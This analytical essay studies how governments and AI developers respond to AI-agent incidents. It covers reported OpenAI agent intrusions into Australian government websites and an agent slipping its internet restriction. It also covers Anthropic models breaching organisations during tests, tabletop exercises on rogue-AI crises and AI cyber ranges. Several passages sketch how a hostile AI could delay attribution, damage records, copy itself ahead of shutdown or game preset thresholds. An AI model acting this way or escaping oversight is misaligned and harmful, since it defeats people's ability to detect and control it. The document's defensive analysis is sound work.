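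Waiting the extra month did not produce a reliable account, either. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. By the end of September it was saying that the model had done so, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The list of affected bodies also changed. Marles said on 24 September that the agents' dealings with three other government sites appeared to be entirely normal. By Kwon's hearing on 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five government websites.

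The agent had long finished its work by the time anyone in Australia read the email, so the delay did not help it. But the flaw presumably stayed open throughout the northern summer, and any other attacker who found it could have used it. Evidence can also be lost during a delay. Under the common 90-day limit on network logs, the records of 19 June would have been deleted on about 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the flaw and five days before it asked OpenAI for details.

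The case closely fits the definition of a coordination failure. OpenAI had the information, Services Australia could repair the portal, and ministers had the authority to demand answers from OpenAI. Services Australia and the ministers acted fairly promptly once they knew enough, but OpenAI, which knew first, did not.

### Australia's review and planned law

Ministers moved quickly once the news reached them. About five days later, on 24 September, Albanese announced the breach in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly. The same day, the government set up a taskforce, started a forensic investigation and ordered a rapid review. The emails show staff had worried that OpenAI would publish the story before the government was ready.

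In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) asked whether Australia's laws, governance and information-sharing were fit to deal with a cyber incident involving AI. Most of the five topics concern who must tell whom, who is in charge and what happens to companies that break the rules, while one covers strengthening the government's networks. Albanese had also promised that investigators would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach.

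The public still does not know the answer. On 10 November the government accepted and published all 18 of the review's recommendations but kept the report itself secret, and Albanese suggested that the reason was national security. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Marles as saying that the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". That may be true of the systems that matter most, but outsiders cannot compare his claim with what the reviewers found about the portal.

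The recommendations are cautious. The third asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, although Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting by AI companies. EconoTimes points out that the third recommendation creates no duty and sets no starting date. Others ask for stronger basic defences, AI training for staff and fewer government systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Agencies in charge of national crisis plans must work out by the end of 2026 how AI could affect the hazards in those plans.

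The government went further than the reviewers in some respects. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the government will create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and it plans to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. It is also considering new duties for AI companies, including notifying the government rapidly of incidents and letting outsiders evaluate their models.

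A reporting law would deal with only part of the delay. If a law had given OpenAI three days to report what it had found by 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email on 15 August, 26 days sooner. That would have been worthwhile, but the email would still have arrived 57 days after an operation that seems to have taken about an hour. Only better monitoring, by OpenAI or by the agency, could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

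Closing old websites and strengthening basic defences would help against the next agent, whoever runs it. After the breach, the minister responsible asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected data site. Like a playbook, these measures raise the skill an intruder needs but add little novelty.

Two of the recommendations may conflict. The first is for the government to consider protecting companies that promptly report AI incidents and near misses, much as existing rules limit its use of some information about cyber incidents. The second is to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search its old records. A company that might be prosecuted for what it found would have less reason to search, unless the protection were strong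 or the search compulsory.

The argument for criminal penalties is that fines may not be enough. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said such companies are so wealthy that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, wanted to make sure no one could claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

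OpenAI itself will not face criminal penalties over the breach. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If that is right, the police were waiting for a formal report even though the Prime Minister and his deputy had publicly asked whether OpenAI broke the law.

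Australian officials could act faster when they faced a clear technical problem. In October they took down several government websites and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. Officials didn't have to decide whether a law applied or who should be told before taking the sites down.

### Pauses at the AI companies

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, a step no government had taken. It disclosed the pause on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

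OpenAI had to stop again within a month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India links this pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

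A pause is a highly predictable response, and any agent that has read the news could expect one. But expecting it does not help an agent much if the agent is running on the computers about to be switched off. Unlike the speculators of 1992, OpenAI's agents showed no sign of having prepared for the defenders' response. A hostile agent could try to prepare by copying itself to other computers beforehand.

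The first pause came too late, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could not have paused anything in response to the Medicare breach before August because it did not yet know about the breach. The incident of 20 September came only about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so whatever it had fixed by then was not enough. OpenAI responded to this incident much faster than to the Medicare breach, which suggests that it was watching its agents more closely.

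### Older incidents come to light

Anthropic had similar incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a harmful software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. The earliest break-in was in April, roughly three to four months before the disclosure, a delay comparable to the one in Australia. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. It also halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

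The timing suggests that the developers learned from one another's incidents. Anthropic's disclosure came ten days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the same attack prompted OpenAI to search for older cases. One break-in that the victim noticed thus brought to light several others that the victims might never have found. The last stage of response lag went fairly well here, since a discovery in one place led people elsewhere to look for the same problem.

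By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents involving agents that did things their users had not intended. Someone at each organisation has to read the notice, believe it, find the flaw and repair it. Services Australia took five days just to confirm the flaw, and some of the others probably have no round-the-clock security centre and no one who checks the mailbox every day.

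The number of known incidents is a poor guide to how often agents break into systems. OpenAI found many cases because it kept detailed records and searched them at great expense. A developer that did neither would have nothing to report. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government systems, and its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said "we have looked". This is somewhat reassuring, but the inquiry had to take his word for it.

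Nearly everything defenders learned about these agents after the Hugging Face attack came from the companies that ran them. OpenAI's records showed what its agents had done, and its staff chose to look at them and eventually to tell the victims. Defenders can rely on developers in this way only while the agents leave accurate records on computers the developer controls. None of these agents seems to have been trying to take power. An agent that was trying to do so would have an obvious reason to damage the records or escape from those computers first.

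It also works only while the developers are willing. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such incidents, and acknowledged that for now they could choose whether to tell anyone. OpenAI had taken about four weeks to notify the authorities, and Orr said Anthropic would do so within days.

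## Officials and AI agents in simulated crises

The break-in that Australian ministers learned about in September 2026 had done little damage and had ended three months earlier. No government has yet had to respond to AI agents while they were still doing serious harm. The closest substitutes for a real case are exercises in which officials act out such a crisis and tests in which real AI agents attack simulated networks.

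### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, ran one such exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The exercise takes two hours, needs no preparation and suits 10 to 16 participants. They play the senior officials who advise the President on national security, while a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

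In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

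Players preferred different responses depending on whom they blamed, and those responses were incompatible. The table's last column is an inference from the scenario, not a RAND finding.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Likely effect on a rogue AI, if one was really responsible |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Little direct effect, and later cooperation with China becomes much harder |
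| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | Useful contacts, but a search for the wrong culprit |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks | Directly limits its spread |

Many players thought existing capabilities would be insufficient whoever was responsible, and that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines, and said the United States had neither thought this through nor built the means to do it. They did not know which systems to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some also doubted that ordinary communications would still work.

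Part of this pessimism came from the script, in which the agents spread across the world before the players knew they existed. The players might have been much more hopeful in a scenario where somebody caught the agents on the first day.

The sample was also small. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted entirely of officials, while another had one official among twelve players. Smith and colleagues report the number of runs in which each concern came up, but they did not set out to measure how often or how quickly a given decision would be made. The exercises are therefore better evidence of what officials would find missing in a crisis than of what they would do.

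Role-play is another limitation, because a player risks nothing by recommending a move against China. A real official might be more cautious, or might have days of staff work to rely on instead of two hours of discussion. The players also started from courses of action that RAND had drawn up, so it is hard to judge how inventive a real government would be, which matters most for novelty.

### Whether uncertainty protects the defenders

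Officials respond more slowly when they don't know who is attacking. Their uncertainty might also make the response harder for the attacker to predict, because the attacker can't tell whom they will blame. If so, the same uncertainty that delays the response would also make the situation more novel for a hostile AI.

The exercises give only limited support to this idea. An AI that thought the three responses in the table were equally likely would guess wrong two times in three. But only the lockdown directly threatens the AI, so it could prepare for that and ignore the other two.

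The players also looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. An attacker can foresee such measures fairly easily because they don't depend on whom officials blame. If officials take only these measures while they investigate, uncertainty about who is responsible makes their early response more predictable as well as slower.

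Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming had a different effect. Players said it would make them lean towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if that action caused disruption of its own. So a frightened government might take drastic action without waiting for attribution. That could hurt the real attacker or start a confrontation with the wrong country.

The players proposed the widest range of ideas in the second turn, once they knew what they were fighting. Their suggestions for attacking the agents ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Some thought civilians should be encouraged to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. An AI would struggle to predict which of these measures it would face, and several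 would interfere with it directly. The argument against takeover relies on novel responses like these, but the players suggested them only after the agents had had a week to spread.

RAND's designers chose that week-long delay, so it is not evidence of how long attribution takes. OpenAI took nine days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. A hostile AI could try to delay attribution by planting evidence that pointed to China. That would delay the lockdown and might set two governments against each other when they needed to cooperate. Players in all four runs considered cooperation with China vital against a rogue AI and suggested setting up a private channel with China beforehand.

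The simulated agents planted no evidence because they could not react. In the second turn, the players received the same news whatever they had recommended in the first. We can't learn from an exercise like this whether a response would have worked, or whether the AI would have found a way around it.

Exercises do not have to be scripted in this way. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes a five-day exercise, held by the UK Ministry of Defence in February 2026, in which human teams attacked and defended simulated networks. But those teams did not have to decide whether to go to war or switch off a country's robots.

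### European officials and the threshold for a crisis

RAND's European branch used a similar two-turn format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. It worked with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members in each session. That makes 45 to 60 in all, about three times as many as in the American runs.

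In the simulated crisis, criminals rather than a rogue AI carried out large-scale cyberattacks. They used FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had public funding and support. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were public, so anyone could run a copy. The government could no longer limit the attacks by pressuring one company.

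The American players knew at once that they had an emergency because 26 people were dead, but they did not know who had caused it. The European players knew roughly what was causing the attacks but could not agree whether they amounted to a national crisis or a routine problem. Shamir and colleagues report that, without clear triggers, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The delay therefore came from deciding rather than from identifying the cause, as it had at Silicon Valley Bank.

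The officials therefore wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. Suppose a government announces that it will declare an emergency once cyberattacks have disabled 50 hospitals in a week. Ministers then won't have to argue at that point about whether the attacks are serious enough. But an attacker who has read the announcement can stop at 49. A government could reduce this risk by watching several kinds of harm, keeping some thresholds secret and leaving itself free to act early.

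National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first. Governments also depended on the developer's account of its own model's risks. Because the state had backed the developer, acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. An AI whose developer was important to the government might gain time for the same reason, without having to do anything.

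The European exercises are better evidence of how officials behave than RAND's American runs, but weaker evidence about takeover. Their scenarios involved criminals misusing a model, who want money and can be arrested, rather than an AI pursuing its own aims.

### What governments have planned

The American players complained that there was no plan, which fits the published record fairly well. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) finds that very little work covers what to do after an AI has begun operating outside human control, and that most of the directly relevant work appeared within the previous year. The frameworks he lists come from RAND and other research organisations. Governments may have secret plans, but the officials who played the Robot Insurgency exercise did not seem to know of a usable one.

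China has gone further than most countries in writing AI into its emergency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies at companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines divide incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover everything from preparation to recovery.

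But Zhang and colleagues think that China's current measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. They propose that developers commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. It may well be the better approach, but it would not help officials already dealing with a rogue AI.

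Western rules focus on reporting. The EU's code of practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines can help governments learn of incidents sooner after developers do, but they do not settle what governments should do next.

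Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. Circuit-breakers are automatic interventions, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use after a steep fall. For an AI that is deliberately resisting control, he recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures, from closer monitoring and isolating particular systems to shutting down power grids and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

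A circuit-breaker can act before anyone has worked out the cause, which removes much of the response lag. But it is also very predictable, so an AI that knows the trigger can stay just below it or set it off on purpose to cause disruption. Gruetzemacher similarly argues against relying on circuit-breakers because a hostile AI would adapt and work against the response.

His scheme still requires someone to decide whether an AI is hostile or merely malfunctioning. The Robot Insurgency players could not tell which in the first turn and asked for better ways to find out. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should work even if both work poorly. That seems right for circuit-breakers but optimistic for the stronger measures, because few leaders would switch off a power grid without being fairly sure of the reason.

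He also recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more resilient, so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown. An AI considering a takeover would then be less sure of success. The greater chance of a shutdown could deter the AI even if the defenders were no more inventive and the AI knew exactly what a shutdown involved.

### AI agents on simulated networks

In the officials' exercises, people could adapt but the AI could not. In AISI's tests, real AI agents can change their approach, but no human defends the networks.

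The tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture and an industrial control system that takes seven. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the corporate range, called "The Last Ones".

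| Range | Date in 2026 | Complete successes | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| The Last Ones | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | May | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| Zero Energy (corporate) | December | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none | Automated protection, but no security team |

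AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no defenders. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the ranges also lacked defensive software and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls the networks "undefended" and adds that the agents started with access to them.

With only ten runs, the success rates are rough. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and twelve in twelve with a true rate as low as 74%. But the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, and the two Astra models is too large to attribute to chance.

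Zero Energy was a much harder test than the earlier ranges. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by AISI, security specialists reviewed the design and AISI did not plant a route to success. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

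Some of the test conditions helped the agents. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a mistake in the network's set-up let the agents reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI will correct the mistake and test agents from both outside and inside the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off and that the machines lacked recent security updates. But the network also had no employees to deceive and no neglected old machines, which real intruders often exploit.

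These results are further evidence that agents can keep working when a situation is unfamiliar. Help Net Security reports that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Nobody had planned a path for the agents to find, so a memorised sequence of moves would probably not have been enough.

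But, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, the novelty did not come from an opponent. The network changed little during each run, so what an agent discovered in the second hour was still true in the fourteenth. A security team could have changed passwords, moved machines or shut off part of the network, forcing the agent to work out which of its earlier discoveries still held. Zero Energy does not show how well it would have done this.

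### What a security team could change

Even a security team that only found and removed intruders could greatly reduce the agents' success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. If an agent always succeeds when it gets that long, the team is equally likely to catch it at any moment, and being caught ends the attempt, then the agent that needs more time is less likely to succeed.

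| Time in which the team catches half of all intruders | GPT-6.2 Astra finishes first | GPT-6 Astra finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 97% | 92% |
| 1 day | 64% | 29% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 2.5% |
| 1 hour | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 7 trillion |

Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went undetected for a median of 14 days. The agents' success rates in AISI's tests would hardly change against defenders that slow, but the agents would almost never finish against a team that usually needs an hour to detect them. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance against the eight-hour team would also rise from 26% to about 63% if it matched its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

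Real agents might do better than the table suggests by hiding or keeping a second way in. They might also do worse, because an agent that constantly sets off alerts gives the team far more to notice than a careful human spy does. AISI's early ranges could not show which is more likely, since the agents had no reason to avoid detection.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents open cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, provides a little evidence from elsewhere. It found that agents could alter their malicious code to get past defences on individual machines, but they left warning signs under defensive pressure and their results varied a lot from run to run. The paper appeared in June, before the Astra models, so its conclusion that AI systems are far from reliable attackers may already be out of date.

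*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compares two of the models that AISI later used on Zero Energy. In tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. At evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. The newer model, Astra, was much better at attacking but not noticeably better at hiding. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, so Astra's success there may be a poor guide to how it would do against people who were looking for it.

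Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who made a similar distinction. He said the Zero Energy results were no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team". But he urged organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and warned that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Many organisations have no security team watching at night, so a test without one may be fairly realistic for them.

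## Defenders who use AI

Haigh urged organisations to fix flaws within hours, which most could do only if AI did much of the work. AI already does some defensive jobs very fast, but that helps only if those jobs were causing the delay. For example, BlueDot's early warning did little for the response to COVID-19, because governments lost most of their time later.

### A contest in finding and fixing flaws

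DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real software for flaws and wrote patches for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the software and wrote patches for 11. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

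DARPA's widely repeated figure of $152 is the cost per task, not per fixed flaw. A task could be a patch, proof that a flaw existed, a verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. One team working alone would have spent less, since the seven teams often duplicated each other's work. The presentation also shows that all 11 patches for real flaws were for software written in Java. The teams patched none of the six real flaws in C, a language common in operating systems and industrial devices.

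Checking the patches took much more work than generating them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, gave two fairly simple AI tools the planted flaws, along with inputs that triggered them, and each tool correctly patched about half. The model fees came to about $340. Reviewers then spent two person-weeks checking the patches by hand, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. At $50 an hour, their time would cost about twelve times as much as the model fees.

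The contest also tested whether the systems could keep running. Zhang and colleagues found that the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through, and that the winner built much of its lead after that. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. A defender who relies on one such system might have no defence for days if it stops.

Nobody attacked the software during the 2025 final. In an earlier DARPA contest, which ended in 2016, the systems attacked and defended against one another. The 2025 results show that AI can shorten the work of writing a fix, but they provide little evidence of how it would do against an opponent who responds to the fix.

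### Fixes that wait for volunteers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models that AISI had tested on its ranges. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

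Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many of them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for these projects on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) quotes the totals for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

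| Programme | Flaws | Patches | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 found | 43 written | 80% |
| DARPA final, real flaws | 18 found | 11 written | 61% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 reported | 97 released | 6% |
| Anthropic's open-source scans, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 reported | 629 released | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled between May and November, but the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At three a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

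Most of the candidate flaws have not reached the maintainers. By November the models had found 37,966, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those as real, so the unreviewed candidates probably include many real flaws too. Anthropic calls independent human review "the rate limiting step".

Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. About five months into the programme, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, compared the dashboard, which showed 421 patched flaws, with Anthropic's own detailed ledger, which listed 202 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The security writer Bruce Schneier thinks there is "something fishy" about the data and objects that Anthropic will not release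 the details (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). Anthropic says it probably misses some patches because maintainers often release them without an announcement. These disputes are about how large and dangerous the backlog is, but all sides agree that finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them.

Organisations that fix their own software have done better. In three weeks, companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies' control over their own code. An open-source maintainer has to read a stranger's report and find time to act on it.

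The UK government is in a similar position to those companies when it works on its own systems. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that two government pilots using AI have helped find and patch more than 1,000 flaws. The article doesn't say how serious the flaws were or how many were found in total, so the pilots might have fixed nearly all of them or left a large backlog. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced plans to build on the pilots but warned that AI agents would probably breach the country's defences anyway.

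### Checking, approving and installing

Open-source maintainers were overloaded before Glasswing, partly because people were sending them many poor reports written with AI. Several told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Some schemes that pay outsiders for finding software flaws have closed or paused. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* describes how cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its paid scheme after poor and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed the people sorting them. It still accepts unpaid reports. HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes, paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty because reports were arriving faster than maintainers could fix the flaws.

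The US government's national database of software flaws has also had to ration its work. In 2025 its analysts added details to almost 42,000 entries, about 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that attackers already use and software that matters to the government.

FIRST, an international association of security teams, is more reassuring. It expects about 181 new public flaws a day in 2026, but only about 7% of them, or 13 a day, are likely enough to be exploited to need prompt action. The urgent work has hardly grown. Atkinson largely accepts this but replies that somebody still has to work out which 13 matter. That seems right, so AI would probably help more by sorting flaws than by finding more of them.

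Installation takes even longer in some places. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency that helped to run DARPA's contest, who said that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors. If a supplier spent two weeks of those 491 days writing the patch, and AI cut that to 45 minutes, a hospital would still be vulnerable for about 477 days, a reduction of less than 3%.

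DARPA has tried to bring the contest's systems to the companies that run power, water and other critical services. By March 2026 the finalists had found another 83 flaws in more than 30 open-source projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others thought their own staff were good enough. Still others wanted the help but could not get permission to accept it, which Theori's Tyler Nighswander called the biggest limitation so far.

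The delay before installation is especially dangerous because every patch gives attackers information. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was, and AI makes this comparison faster. If suppliers use AI to release patches sooner but hospitals don't install them any sooner, the earlier releases might leave those hospitals worse off, because attackers can learn about the flaws earlier while the hospitals remain exposed for just as long.

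### Searching for old break-ins

AI has made it possible to find break-ins that people would otherwise have missed. At one run a minute each, about 9,000 people would need a year to check a billion of the training and evaluation runs in OpenAI's AI-assisted search for old incidents.

Information Age reports that the search covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI expects it to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. At that rate, three months would cost at least $45 million. Few victims could afford such a search, and none would have the agents' records to search.

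One discovery from OpenAI's search shows how AI and people can shorten different stages of response lag. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents got into a New South Wales government website and reached old non-public data on bushfires. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. OpenAI had taken 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. Criticism had probably made its staff much quicker to pass on bad news. But the search found the New South Wales break-in at least 91 days after it happened, so detection was still very slow.

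The same technology can work much faster when it monitors events as they happen. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The bank could stop the payment because the money had not yet gone through and the bank did not need anyone else's permission.

### Emergency lending without a meeting

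Central banks face a harder decision than whether to stop one payment, and AI could leave them little time to make it. Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada argue in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025) that banks' AI systems will usually calm markets by absorbing small shocks, but that in a serious crisis every system will try to sell first. A crisis that once took days or weeks could then be over in minutes or hours, leaving no time for a weekend meeting like the one after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

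Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that supervisory authorities build their own AI systems. Laws often stop authorities from sharing the data they would need to train one, so they propose that each authority train a model on its own computers and share only the resulting weights. The authorities can then combine these weights in a common system without seeing one another's records.

Supervisors' systems would also communicate directly with banks' systems. A supervisor could ask each bank's AI what it would sell if bond prices fell by 10%, add up the answers, work out how much further those sales would push prices down, and ask again. This might show how large a shock would make all the banks sell at once. It would also let officials test a response before they needed it.

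Danielsson and Uthemann's most radical proposal is emergency lending that starts automatically once markets cross a set threshold. Officials would agree in advance on the threshold, who could borrow and what they must pledge as security. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably also need AI that can choose a response itself, since a fixed rule can't cover every crisis.

Automatic lending is useful because it is predictable as well as fast. Suppose a bank would lose 2% by selling its bonds at once, 40% by waiting if nobody rescued the market, and nothing by waiting if a rescue came in time. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of a timely rescue is above 95%. A bank's AI that puts the chance lower, because officials may not agree in time, will therefore sell, and the sale may start the crisis it was meant to avoid. In *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI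 Threats to Financial Stability*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that a preset rule could prevent some runs because the banks' AI systems would know that help was coming.

Danielsson and Uthemann are not especially optimistic about supervisors' use of AI. Every serious crisis differs from earlier ones, so the data needed to detect it often does not exist until it is too late. Supervisors also fix the weaknesses they know about, and the next crisis tends to begin elsewhere. AI would therefore be least reliable when its decisions mattered most. Step 3 of the argument, about a hostile AI's repertoire, applies equally to a defending AI, which could fail when an attacker did something new.

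A hostile AI could also exploit the automatic lending. Britain's promise in 1992 to buy pounds at a fixed price gave speculators a buyer, and a central bank that promises to lend against bonds on fixed terms could similarly give an attacker a lender. The attacker could push prices down to the threshold and then borrow against bonds it had bought cheaply. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend lending less than the bonds are worth, which would make this less profitable but would not deter an AI that wanted disruption rather than money.

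### How much faster a repertoire would go stale

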